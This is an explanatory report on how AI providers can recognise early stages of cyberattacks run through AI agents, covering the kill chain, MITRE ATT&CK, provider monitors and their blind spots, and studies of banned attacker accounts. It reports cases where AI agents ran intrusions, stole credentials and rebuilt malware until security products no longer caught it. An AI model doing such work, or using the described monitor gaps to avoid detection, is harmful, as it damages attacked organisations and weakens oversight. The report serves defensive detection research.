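# Recognizing the early stages of a cyberattack in conversations with AI agents

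## What are the stages of a cyberattack, and which of them can a conversation show?

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, disrupt or misuse someone else's computers, usually to steal data, extort money or do damage. In most attacks, the attacker has to pick a target, find out what software it runs, prepare tools, get in, and work out what is on the network before taking or breaking anything. Defenders divide this work into stages because each one leaves different traces and gives them a different chance to intervene.

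Attackers now do some of this work through AI agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a command line or a web browser and reading their results until it finishes the job. When somebody asks an agent to survey a company's servers, the firm that runs the agent has the request on its systems, perhaps before the company has noticed anything. *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, a report from the industrial security firm Dragos, documents how an unidentified attacker used commercial AI to compromise 11 Mexican government organizations and a municipal water utility between December 2025 and February 2026.

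This report is about people who use an AI agent to attack others. Hijacking, in which an outsider takes control of an agent and turns it against its own user, is a different problem. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, keeps a separate catalog called ATLAS for attacks on AI systems themselves.

### The kill chain

The classic list of stages comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a 2011 paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, three employees of the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. They borrowed the term "kill chain" from the US armed forces, who use it for the six steps of an attack on a target (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess). It is called a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole attack. A network intruder also has to complete a chain of steps, which the paper divides into seven stages.

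In reconnaissance, the attacker chooses and researches targets, for instance by combing conference proceedings and mailing lists for email addresses and working relationships. In weaponization, the attacker combines an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) with a program for remote access and packages both for delivery, often in an ordinary-looking document. Delivery brings the package to the target. During exploitation the attacker's code runs, and installation then gives the attacker a lasting way back in. Command and control connects the compromised machine to a server the attacker operates. The attacker pursues the goal of the attack, typically stealing data, only in the seventh stage, "actions on objectives".

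The model's central claim is that the intruder must get through every stage, so "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". Defenders often complain of the opposite, that they have to be right every time and the attacker only once.

Breaking the chain stops an intrusion attempt, but it may not stop the attacker. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by the same group over seven months. In December, the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered a previously unknown exploit. In March, the group repackaged the exploit, sent it through new infrastructure, and got past the defenses that had worked in December, but a defense at another stage stopped the attempt. By June, the defenders had layered protection from weaponization through command and control. They stopped all three attempts, but the group remained active. An AI company that closes an attacker's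 account is in much the same position as the defenders in December, because the attacker can come back.

The claim also depends on every stage being necessary, but an attacker who buys or otherwise obtains existing access to a target can skip most of them. MITRE catalogs this technique as Acquire Access. A defense at a skipped stage would not catch that attacker.

The model has aged well on timing. If defenders detect an intrusion at one stage, they must assume all the earlier stages succeeded. Conventional incident response began only after exploitation, and Hutchins and colleagues argued that this made the defenders' lateness a self-fulfilling prophecy. They wanted detection to move earlier, toward the preparatory stages.

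### ATT&CK

MITRE's other catalog, ATT&CK, has become the common vocabulary for attacker behavior. MITRE built it to help with an internal research project on detecting intruders who had already broken in. According to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the first model dates from September 2013, and MITRE released a version to the public in May 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics.

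A tactic is the attacker's immediate aim, and a technique is a way to achieve it. For example, stealing credentials is a tactic, and extracting stored passwords from an operating system is a technique. Many techniques have sub-techniques, and the most specific level is procedures, the particular ways real attackers have carried out a technique. MITRE compiles its catalog mainly from public incident reports, so new behavior tends to enter it after someone has detected and reported it.

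The kill chain's phases form a sequence, while ATT&CK's tactics are unordered, and this is the most important difference between them here. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that attackers change their aims as they go, so the tactics follow no set order and some may never occur in a given intrusion. Strom and colleagues describe tactics as "tags", and one technique can carry several. A defender who matches a request to an ATT&CK technique learns what the user may be trying to do, but cannot tell from the match alone how far along an attack is. Whether attacks run by agents still go through their stages in order is a separate question.

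Version 18 of MITRE's ATT&CK came out in October 2025, SecurityWeek reported in *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS*. Before the next major revision, the matrix for enterprise networks had 14 tactics. Two come before any access: Reconnaissance (gathering information for later operations) and Resource Development (acquiring infrastructure, accounts and tools). Initial Access is getting into the network, and Execution is running malicious code. Persistence is keeping a foothold, Privilege Escalation is gaining higher permissions, Defense Evasion is avoiding detection, and Credential Access is stealing account names and passwords. Discovery is finding out what the environment contains, Lateral Movement is moving through it, and Collection is gathering data of interest. The remaining three are Command and Control, Exfiltration (stealing the data) and Impact (manipulating,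 interrupting or destroying systems).

MITRE's catalog now has 15 enterprise tactics. Version 19, announced in MITRE's *Updates* for April 2026, split Defense Evasion into Stealth, which covers attackers who hide their actions or make them look normal, and Defense Impairment, which covers attackers who break security tools so that, in MITRE's definition, defenders cannot see or trust what is happening. The current release is version 20, of October 13, 2026, with a minor revision since. MITRE's *Updates* for October 2026 list 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. The release adds techniques that involve AI and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Comparisons between studies have to account for the version, because work that sorted behavior under the version 18 headings used Defense Evasion, a category that no longer exists. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*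 (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used the catalog to classify misuse of AI in attacks that Anthropic had investigated.

### Reconnaissance, discovery and two kinds of staging

Reconnaissance and discovery both involve gathering information, but ATT&CK distinguishes them by whether the attacker has gained access. MITRE defines reconnaissance as collecting information, actively or passively, that can help in targeting a victim. It includes reading the victim's website and looking up who registered its domain, neither of which has to arouse suspicion. Discovery happens after a compromise, when the intruder learns about the system and the internal network before deciding how to act.

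The same scanning command can count as Reconnaissance or Discovery, depending on whether the person running it is outside the network or already has a foothold inside. Under Reconnaissance, MITRE lists Active Scanning (T1595 in its catalog), which means probing a victim's systems over the network, including for vulnerabilities. Under Discovery, it lists Network Service Discovery (T1046), which means finding out what services run on other machines, and it names vulnerability scans among the common methods. A conversation may or may not reveal whether the person already has access.

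The kill chain has no separate stage for discovery. An intruder exploring the internal network has already gained access and is well into the attack, even though a request to list the machines on a network sounds like an early step.

"Staging" is similarly ambiguous, since ATT&CK uses the word for two activities at opposite ends of an attack. MITRE's *Stage Capabilities* (2021), technique T1608, describes how an attacker places tools on servers or web services before the intrusion so that they are ready for use. MITRE's *Data Staged* (2017), technique T1074, describes how an attacker who is already inside gathers the collected data in one location before taking it out. An alarm raised when tools are staged may come before the victim has lost anything, but one raised when data is staged may leave very little time to respond.

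Much of the staging of tools happens where the target organization can't see it, so MITRE suggests that the target's defenders may do better to focus on detecting related stages, such as initial access. But if the attacker has an AI agent upload the tools, that activity is visible to the agent.

### What the agent's provider can see

An AI agent typically works in a loop. The user types a request, and the model replies with either text or a tool call, which is a structured instruction to run a command, open a page or edit a file. Software around the model carries out the instruction, sometimes on the provider's machines and often on the user's, and returns the output to the model as text. The model uses the output to generate the next call. A short request can set off a long series of calls before the user types again.

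A provider that hosts the model processes all of this text, so it can in principle inspect the requests, tool calls and results. It usually does this with a monitor, a separate system that reads the agent's traffic and flags or blocks it. The monitor reads the traffic by session, which is one continuous conversation, including its tool calls and their results.

A user's requests can leave out much of what the AI does during an attack. Dragos reports that in the Mexican case, the AI identified a neighboring network of operational technology, which controls physical equipment, although nobody had prompted it about industrial systems. A monitor that read only the user's messages would have found no request for this step, though the tool calls and their results would have shown it.

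A sensor in the target's network records traffic whichever tool produced it, including tools that have nothing to do with AI. The people who run the sensor know which accounts belong to staff, what a normal day looks like and whether an authorized test is under way, and they can check whether an intrusion succeeded. But they don't know the attacker's stated purpose or what he did before he touched their systems. The AI provider can't see what happens outside the session, such as steps the attacker takes by hand, a program that the agent wrote and the attacker runs a week later, or work done with a rival company's model or a freely downloadable one on the attacker's own hardware. It also can't easily check a user's claim to have the system owner's permission.

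For each stage, the table shows the means of detection that Hutchins and colleagues listed and what a session could contain. The last column follows from how the loop works and assumes that the attacker uses the agent for that stage.

| Stage | Detection at the target, 2011 | What a session could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Web traffic analysis | Questions about the organization and its staff; scans and their results |
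| Weaponization | Network intrusion detection | Requests for code, drafts, test results |
| Delivery | An alert user | The text of a message; its sending, if the agent has access to email |
| Exploitation | Intrusion detection on the machine | The command and the target's response, if the agent runs it |
| Installation | Intrusion detection on the machine | Commands on the compromised machine |
| Command and control | Network intrusion detection | Help with setting up the connection; later traffic only if it passes through the agent |
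| Actions on objectives | Audit logs | Searches, file collection and transfers that the agent performs |

The provider's advantage is greatest in the top two rows. An attacker can do much of his research without visiting the target's website, and he builds his tools on his own machines, so the target's network sensors can at best detect the finished tools when they arrive. An agent that helps with either task produces a written record of it. However, many requests in these rows are dual-use, meaning they serve attackers and legitimate administrators or defenders equally well. The evidence is less ambiguous further down the table, but there is less time to act on it.

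### Three meanings of "early"

Early detection can mean detecting an attack before the attacker gains access to the target's systems. This is closest to what Hutchins and colleagues meant when they urged defenders to move up the kill chain. It can also mean detecting the attack before it does irreversible harm. In that case, the attacker may have been inside for weeks but has not yet taken data out or wiped the servers. In ATT&CK's terms, detection has to come before Exfiltration or Impact succeeds.

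Early detection can also mean detecting an attack before the agent itself does anything harmful. The harm window is the part of a session from the agent's first harmful commitment to the execution of the attacker's goal, and an alarm is early in this sense if it comes before that window begins.

An alarm can come before one of these events but after another. Suppose an attacker logs in to a company's network with a stolen password and only then starts a session with an agent. Any alarm in that session comes after access, but it could well come before any files are stolen, and an alarm at the opening request may also come before the agent does anything harmful. Now suppose somebody has an agent write malicious code for an attack planned for next month. An alarm at the end of that session would come after the agent has done harmful work, but before access and before any damage to the victim.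 A claim that a monitor catches attacks "early" therefore means little until we know which event the alarm comes before.

### Measures of detection

Strom and colleagues use the ipconfig command to show why a match with the ATT&CK catalog should not trigger an alarm by itself. Running ipconfig, a standard Windows command that displays a computer's network settings, counts in ATT&CK as System Network Configuration Discovery because intruders have used it to learn about the network they are in. But people also run it all the time to find out why their connection has failed. Strom and colleagues argue that alerting an analyst every time would be excessive, and that it may be enough to keep a record for someone to consult later.

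Recall is the share of real attacks that a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. Improving one can worsen the other. For example, a monitor that alerted on every ipconfig command would miss few intruders who used it, but would also flag many people troubleshooting a broken connection.

Most monitors produce something like a suspicion score and raise an alarm when it reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold generally catches more attacks, and catches them sooner, but also causes more false alarms. Recall alone doesn't measure how early attacks are caught, since a monitor that flags an attack at the first scan can have the same recall as one that flags it when the last file is being stolen. A figure for early detection therefore has to include the point in the attack by which the alarm was raised.

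The base rate is the share of all sessions that belong to an attack. It depends on who uses the service, not on the quality of the monitor, and it affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. Where attacks are rare, even a monitor that seldom flags a harmless session will raise most of its alarms on innocent people, because there are so many more of them. A test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless sessions hides this problem. The unit of counting also matters, because one attack may run through many sessions and several accounts, which together make up a campaign. A monitor can miss most of a campaign's sessions and still catch the campaign if it flags one of them in time and someone connects it to the rest.

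## What do attackers ask AI models for at each stage?

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI described how five state-backed hacking groups had been using language models. The groups wanted help researching targets and vulnerabilities, writing scripts, and composing deceptive messages. Microsoft also proposed nine techniques specific to language models and mapped them to ATT&CK and ATLAS. Because the list drew on only five groups, readers could not tell from it how common each use was.

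In June 2026, Guru and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published an analysis of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They recorded 13,873 instances of attacker behavior, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics that ATT&CK had at the time. Most of the accounts used Claude to write malware and hide it from security software, and few used it to move around inside a victim's network.

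### How Anthropic mapped the accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team. It banned other accounts that year, but Guru and colleagues selected those with enough detail to map their activity to ATT&CK. They summarized what each account had done, extracted the techniques from the summary, and matched them to version 18 of the catalog. If a summary mentioned that a user had Claude write malware and then disguise the code, they could record both Malware Development and Obfuscated Files or Information.

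This works for an overview of a year's misuse, but it discards information that a monitor would need. The count omits anything the summary left out, and the published totals don't show which technique a user asked for first or how long they took to get to the next. The researchers also knew the accounts were malicious, so they could interpret an ambiguous action, such as a network scan, using everything else the user had done. A monitor that evaluates the scan as it happens has only the session up to that point.

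### What the accounts asked for

Four techniques each appeared in more than half of the accounts. The table groups these and some less common ones by version 18 tactic.

| Technique | ATT&CK tactic | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Develop Capabilities | Resource Development | 69% |
| Malware Development (part of Develop Capabilities) | Resource Development | 67.3% |
| Obfuscated Files or Information | Defense Evasion | 64.7% |
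| Data from Local System | Collection | 55.9% |
| Impair Defenses | Defense Evasion | 54.9% |
| Process Injection | Defense Evasion | 30.3% |
| Any lateral movement technique | Lateral Movement | 6.5% |

Develop Capabilities means building tools for an attack, and 560 of the 574 accounts that did this were building malware. Obfuscation disguises files so that security software doesn't recognize them, while Impair Defenses covers disabling or tampering with that software. Both are forms of Defense Evasion, which appeared in 84.4% of accounts.

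The tactics that usually come late in an attack were rare. Impact and Exfiltration each accounted for 2.8% of the 13,873 observations, Privilege Escalation for 2.4% and Lateral Movement for 0.7%. (The table shows a higher figure for Lateral Movement because it counts accounts with at least one such request.) Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use models more in the early stages of an attack than in the later stages.

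That is plausible, but the counts alone can't establish it. An ATT&CK label describes what a command or piece of code is for, and an attacker may write the code weeks before running it. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which used an earlier, 11-month version of the dataset with 793 accounts, explains that the classification covered both users who had the model write code for a technique and users who had it carry out the technique.

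ATT&CK places Data from Local System under Collection, which normally happens after a break-in, yet 55.9% of the accounts asked for it. Some of those users may have been searching a victim's computer, while others may have been writing a program to do so later. Commentators disagree about whose computer was meant. Guru and colleagues write of harvesting data from compromised systems, but Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026), in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, describe it as data from the attacker's own systems. A provider could settle this for any one account by looking at the tool calls, but the totals don't separate the cases.

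Reconnaissance would give the earliest warning, but the study's text doesn't report the share of accounts that used it. No reconnaissance technique is among the four most common, so each must have appeared in fewer than 54.9% of accounts. The tactic as a whole could still be more common than that if different accounts used different techniques. At least 69% of accounts used Resource Development, since that is the share for Develop Capabilities alone and the tactic also includes techniques such as acquiring servers and accounts.

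Most of the techniques the accounts asked about were already well known. Verizon counted how many programs in MITRE's catalog of malicious software and hacking tools used each technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to match requests to known techniques, but the test could hardly have come out very differently. The researchers had already assigned every observation to a technique in ATT&CK, so they could only measure how rare a technique was within the catalog. A wholly new method would have been assigned to the closest existing technique or left out.

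### The ARiES score

The median account used Claude for 16 techniques. To judge which accounts were the most worrying, Guru and colleagues devised the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, which runs from 0 to 100 and has three components:

- Threat (up to 35 points) covers how clear the user's malicious intent is, how skilled he appears, what threat intelligence links him to, and how he tries to avoid detection. Claude itself grades the skill, from the user's prompts and use of tools.
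- Vulnerability (up to 35 points) covers how much the model can contribute to the requested harm and how risky the interface is. Programming interfaces and coding agents score highest because they can automate actions.
- Impact (up to 30 points) combines the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers with investigators' assessment of the actual or potential consequences.

The score is the sum of threat, vulnerability and impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply the three, on the reasoning that an attack fails if any of them is missing. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that a score would still be meaningful when one component was absent or unclear. Suppose a user with obvious criminal intent has built working malware, but there is no sign yet that he has used it on anyone. If he gets 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, his score is 60 with addition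 but zero with multiplication. Their other example is a novice who accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit while experimenting with a coding agent. They would still want to know about this case, even though the novice has no harmful intent.

Adding points therefore suits early detection, since an attack in preparation has no victim yet. The drawback, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, is that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Things that aren't suspicious in themselves also raise it. A professional hired to test a company's defenses is skilled and may well use a coding agent, so he could collect points under two of the headings without meaning any harm. ARiES may therefore rank known offenders sensibly but be poor at finding them among ordinary users.

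The number of different techniques an account asked for help with correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27), accounting for roughly 7% of the variation in risk. The espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The number of techniques isn't a good guide to skill either. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. On this evidence, a monitor that raised an alarm at a set number of techniques would do badly.

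The techniques an account used were a better guide to its risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole dataset, and Guru and colleagues found no better marker of a high-risk account. Credential dumping and web shells (programs that give an intruder remote control of a web server) were three to five times more common among the highest-risk accounts than overall.

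This may be partly circular, because Guru and colleagues write that activities such as lateral movement carry the highest risk weight in their scoring, so doing them would itself raise an account's score. They checked for circularity in the grade for technical skill, and found that skill correlated with the rest of the score at only 0.28 and that leaving it out barely changed the ranking. They report no similar check for the techniques. Lateral movement is also of limited use for early warning, because an intruder who is moving between a victim's machines has already broken in.

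### The shift toward work inside the network

ARiES rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the study year and 56% in the second half. Guru and colleagues say better detection may have contributed to the increase, but they also saw more users, including some with little skill, asking for help with live operations inside networks.

The techniques changed slightly in the same direction. Account Discovery, which means finding out what accounts exist on a system or network, became 8.9% more frequent and Automated Exfiltration 6.2% more frequent, while Develop Capabilities fell by 12% and Phishing by 8.6%. The most common techniques stayed largely the same, as did the median of 16 techniques per account. Such small changes in the requests make the large rise in risk ratings a little odd. If many accounts had scored just below the threshold for medium risk, a small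 increase in their scores would have moved many of them into that category. The scores also depend on what classifiers and investigators notice, so better detection could have raised them too.

Most of the increase also seems to have been from low to medium. Verizon reports that fewer than 1% of accounts in the 11-month version of the data were rated high or critical.

Later cases are clearer examples of AI doing the work of an intrusion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, the AI directly executed or coordinated parts of the attack. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are, but they do show what a single attacker may request throughout an operation.

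The most complete example is GTG-20006, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage. It targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. For reconnaissance, the group used AI to identify email and remote-access systems and to search public sources for lists of people to target. It then used AI to set up and run its phishing operation. In some intrusions, the AI ran commands on victims' systems, took credentials and moved through the network under the group's direction. AI also helped the group keep its access to compromised accounts and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it.

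Rebuilding malware is hard to assign to a stage because it is preparation, but GTG-20006 was doing it during live operations, when some victims were already compromised. A monitor that treated every request for malware development as a sign of an early-stage attack would have been wrong here.

### Why the study cannot measure early recognition

A monitor has to distinguish attackers from legitimate users, but all 832 accounts in the study belonged to attackers. Of these, 64.7% asked for obfuscation. How suspicious such a request is depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the request is in an attack than in legitimate work. If 1% of legitimate accounts also asked for obfuscation, the ratio would be about 65 and the request would be strong evidence of an attack. If 20% did, perhaps because software companies wanted to make their products harder to copy, the ratio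 would be only about 3. Both percentages are hypothetical, and the real one can't be estimated without a sample of legitimate accounts.

Lateral movement has the same problem. It distinguished the more dangerous banned accounts from the less dangerous ones, but system administrators also log in from one machine to another for their work. We can't tell from the study how well it would separate attackers from administrators.

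How Anthropic selected the 832 accounts probably affects the findings on reconnaissance most. An account was included only if the safeguards or an investigator flagged it, its user did something that justified a ban, and it contained enough detail for the mapping. A user who has Claude write ransomware easily meets all three conditions, but one who only asks which software a company's servers run, and does the rest of the attack elsewhere, may not meet any. The dataset therefore probably underrepresents the attackers whom a provider could only have caught early. It also leaves out every attack that Anthropic missed, so nobody can calculate a monitor's recall from it.

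Guru and colleagues have shown that analysts can map misuse to ATT&CK after the fact, as MITRE has also done for the GTG-1002 campaign. To test early recognition, researchers would have to cut off each account's history after the first few requests, mix in the histories of legitimate users who asked for similar things, and see whether a monitor could still pick out the attackers.

An experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, comes closer to isolating the problem, although it concerns fraud and measured how much models help, not what monitors detect. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) divides three crimes (romance scams, impersonating a chief executive and identity theft) into six stages each, from planning and reconnaissance to evasion and scaling up. The researchers wrote two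 prompts for every stage, in two versions that asked for the same information. One version stated a criminal purpose, and the other gave an innocent one, such as research for a presentation on security.

Most of the 20,088 graded responses from 14 models were of little use to a criminal, with 88.5% in the bottom two of six levels for how directly someone could act on them. But the innocent versions of the prompts got more help than the openly malicious ones. Criminals therefore have a reason to hide their purpose, and doing so doesn't change which stage a request belongs to. A monitor could label every prompt with the correct stage without identifying which users meant harm.

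### What other companies report

Verizon's annual report is mainly a study of breaches, so it can be used to compare what attackers ask for with how they get in. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for initial access in Anthropic's data, and exploiting vulnerabilities made up 32%. Of the breaches Verizon analyzed, 31% began with exploitation and only 16% with phishing. Phishing's share has barely changed in several years. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organizations, even if it helps less experienced groups write better messages. The two sets of figures cover different attackers, and many of the breaches may have involved no AI. Still, a provider shouldn't assume that the requests it sees most often are the ones most likely to lead to a breach.

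Google puts more emphasis on reconnaissance than Anthropic does. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports that attackers were using AI to become more productive at reconnaissance, social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or information) and malware development. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* adds that many government-backed groups used AI throughout their attacks, but especially for reconnaissance and social engineering. In one case, Google saw a suspected Chinese group use the Gemini model to do initial research on targets and then to research phishing techniques. A provider would need to recognize requests like these to catch an attack before the attacker gains access.

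Claude and Gemini may attract similar attacks despite the difference in emphasis. Four fifths of the accounts in Anthropic's study misused Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and people who open a coding agent generally want code. Google's February findings largely concern state groups, which tend to choose their targets carefully and so need to do more research. Google also describes what its analysts observed without giving percentages to compare with Anthropic's.

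Google has also reported that attackers use AI to execute commands autonomously, as well as to develop exploits and conduct reconnaissance. Its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (November 2026) describes attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks.

OpenAI's published cases include malware development and work on particular targets. *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes OpenAI's banning of accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups. The users wanted help with a remote-access program, credential-stealing tools and features to avoid detection, much like the typical account in Anthropic's study. In another case, Chinese-language operators targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American academics and civil society groups. According to a summary by the security firm Anvilogic, they had the model draft deceptive messages in several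 languages and debug parts of their command-and-control software, and OpenAI mapped the behavior to reconnaissance and post-compromise categories. The model made them faster but didn't give them advanced new methods.

Attackers may also use different AI models at different points in their work, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). Cardiet and colleagues at the network security firm Vectra AI expect some attackers to switch to models they can run on their own machines as providers get better at catching misuse. They advise companies to concentrate on detecting intruders inside their own networks, which is also what Vectra sells. If attackers switch models, the first suspicious request a provider sees may not be their first step. Someone who opens an account and immediately asks for malware may have already finished reconnaissance with another company's model.

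## How can a request or command be matched to a known attack technique, and how reliably?

Anthropic's researchers used summaries of each user's activity to label the 832 accounts after the company had banned them. To catch an attack early, a monitor has to assign the labels automatically during the session, before the user's later requests are available.

Most research on automatic labeling has used written reports on past attacks, according to *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues, 2026). Other studies label what attackers typed, using logs from honeypots, decoy computers that defenders set up so that attackers will break in and reveal their methods. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, describes how researchers moved from hand-written rules to trained classifiers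 and then to prompting large language models. It lists accuracy figures from about 70% to over 90%, but the tests behind them differ a great deal, and none used conversations with an AI agent.

### From a command to a label

A labeler is a program that assigns ATT&CK labels to recorded activity. Its designers have to decide whether to label each user request, each command or tool call, or the whole session. The choice matters because one action can set off many others. Lupinacci and colleagues tested a labeler called Trace2ATT&CK on simulated attacks in which a single command led to 24 program executions on average. Labeling each execution separately would give a monitor about two dozen labels for what the user thinks of as one step. Giving the whole session one label would lose the order of the steps.

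Some labelers then narrow the catalog to a few candidates. Trace2ATT&CK can do this with a search. It splits MITRE's technique descriptions into chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the recorded activity in the same way, retrieves five chunks that match it well, and adds them to the language model's prompt. A simpler option is to put every technique's name and catalog number in the prompt. Lupinacci and colleagues found that this helped too, because models often gave the right name for a technique with the wrong catalog number.

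A rule, a trained classifier or a language model can make the final choice. A rule ties a fixed pattern to a fixed label, such as labelling every ipconfig command System Network Configuration Discovery. Rules take little computing power and are predictable, but they can't take account of context. *LogPrécis* (Boffa, Drago and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of rm, the Unix command for deleting files. An intruder may use it to replace the owner's login keys with his own (Persistence), to remove a firewall's configuration (Impact) or to erase his traces (Defense Evasion). A rule that matched only rm would assign the same tactic to all three.

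A classifier learns from examples that experts have labeled. Boffa and colleagues trained one, LogPrécis, on sessions from a honeypot. It splits long sessions into portions of up to 14 statements and processes each portion with the two statements before it and the two after it, which worked better than processing each portion alone. A monitor labeling a live session could also use the earlier statements, but it would have to wait for the later ones.

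A general-purpose language model can match commands to ATT&CK tactics by following instructions, without special training. *OntoLogX* (2025), a system for analyzing honeypot logs, prompts a model with a session's log and a list of tactics with their definitions. The prompt specifies which log entries are the attacker's commands and asks for only the tactics the model is confident about. Asking for only confident answers should reduce the number of wrong labels, but probably also leaves out some correct ones.

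The last step is to put the labels in order. LogPrécis merges consecutive repeats of a tactic, so a session in which someone stops the firewall, then downloads a program and runs it, becomes "Impact, Execution". Boffa and colleagues call such a sequence a fingerprint. They used fingerprints to sort nearly 400,000 different attack scripts into fewer than 3,000 groups.

### An example session in six steps

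Suppose a user gives an agent six requests, one after another. The table shows a plausible label for each, based on MITRE's definitions and the assumption that the agent is working inside the network.

| Step | Request | Plausible label | Tactic | Other labels that could fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the hosts and services on an address range | Network Service Discovery (T1046) | Discovery | Remote System Discovery (Discovery); Active Scanning (Reconnaissance) |
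| 2 | Look up known flaws in the versions found | Obtain Capabilities: Vulnerabilities (T1588.006) | Resource Development | Active Scanning: Vulnerability Scanning (Reconnaissance), if the agent also tests the machines |
| 3 | List the user accounts | Account Discovery (T1087) | Discovery | Gather Victim Identity Information (Reconnaissance) |
| 4 | Gather configuration files that contain passwords | Unsecured Credentials: Credentials In Files (T1552.001) | Credential Access | File and Directory Discovery (Discovery); Data from Local System (Collection) |
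| 5 | Compress a database export | Archive Collected Data (T1560) | Collection | Data Staged (Collection) |
| 6 | Copy it to outside storage | Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567) | Exfiltration | Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol; Transfer Data to Cloud Account (both Exfiltration) |

The request in step 1 doesn't show whether the scan is Reconnaissance or Discovery, but the tool calls might. If the agent reads the account list in step 3 from a machine it has logged in to, the earlier scan was probably Discovery as well. A monitor that had labeled the scan Reconnaissance would then need to change the label.

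Step 4 is the hardest to label because the agent searches through folders, finds passwords and gathers files all at once. Each of these behaviors has its own technique under its own tactic, and all three labels are correct. But a monitor that kept only File and Directory Discovery would record a user looking around and miss that the user now has passwords, which the Credentials In Files label would show.

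The choice of label for step 6 matters less, since all the options belong to Exfiltration. It would be more serious to mistake data leaving the system for tools arriving. Lupinacci and colleagues point out that Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol often relies on the same network utilities as Ingress Tool Transfer, which brings tools into a victim's system. A labeler could therefore confuse the two.

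The labels for the session's six requests are, in order, Discovery, Resource Development, Discovery, Credential Access, Collection, and Exfiltration. Resource Development seems out of place in second position because it normally comes before any access, but an intruder can look up vulnerabilities at any point. An administrator preparing to move a database could also make all six requests and would get the same labels.

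### What the accuracy figures measure

Bridges and colleagues credit LogPrécis with over 90% accuracy. Boffa and colleagues had a pool of five experts label 360 honeypot sessions and used a fifth of these for testing, repeating the experiment with five different splits. Their best model assigned the right tactic to 91.2% of tokens, the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text. More than half of the words in the labeled sessions belonged to one tactic, Discovery, which makes the result less impressive, because a program that always answered "Discovery" would have been right about half the time.

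The model got a session's whole sequence of tactics right in only 66.9% of cases. This is the more useful figure for following an attack through its stages, because small errors add up quickly. If a labeler had a 90% chance of getting each of the six steps in the example session right, and its errors were independent, it would get all six right only 53% of the time.

Choosing among hundreds of techniques is harder than choosing among a handful of tactics. In *Honeypot's Best Friend*, Ozkok, Birinci and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 name the techniques in a sample of 627 requests to decoy Elasticsearch database servers and in 73 lists of commands that intruders had typed after logging in to a decoy machine. Of the labels for the database requests, 72.46% were correct and 11.03% were partly correct, for instance because GPT-4 chose the right technique but the wrong sub-technique. Another 10%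 were wrong, and the remaining 6.51% had been correct in an older version of ATT&CK or referred to entries that MITRE had since renamed or removed.

For the command lists, 98.84% of the labels were correct. Ozkok and colleagues attribute the difference to the commands being well known and following clear patterns. This result is encouraging because an agent's tool calls are often ordinary shell commands. However, the four grades apply only to the labels GPT-4 gave, not to techniques it left out, so a labeler that named only the scan in step 1 could still score well.

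The figures for the third system, SYNAPSE, do take omissions into account. SYNAPSE is a honeypot that uses a language model to imitate a Linux machine, and its labeler achieved 75% precision and 68% recall. For a labeler, precision is the share of its labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the techniques present that it finds. (This is not the same as a monitor's recall.)

*Honeypot and Generative AI* (Gizzarelli, 2024), the thesis that introduced SYNAPSE, reports that GPT-4o carried out the test's 40 attacks against the honeypot, although Bridges and colleagues write that the test used real-world attack data. Gizzarelli chose a different ATT&CK technique for each attack in advance and used it as the correct answer. A language model summarized each attack in a sentence, and a classifier proposed three techniques from that sentence. The labeler succeeded if any of the three was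 correct.

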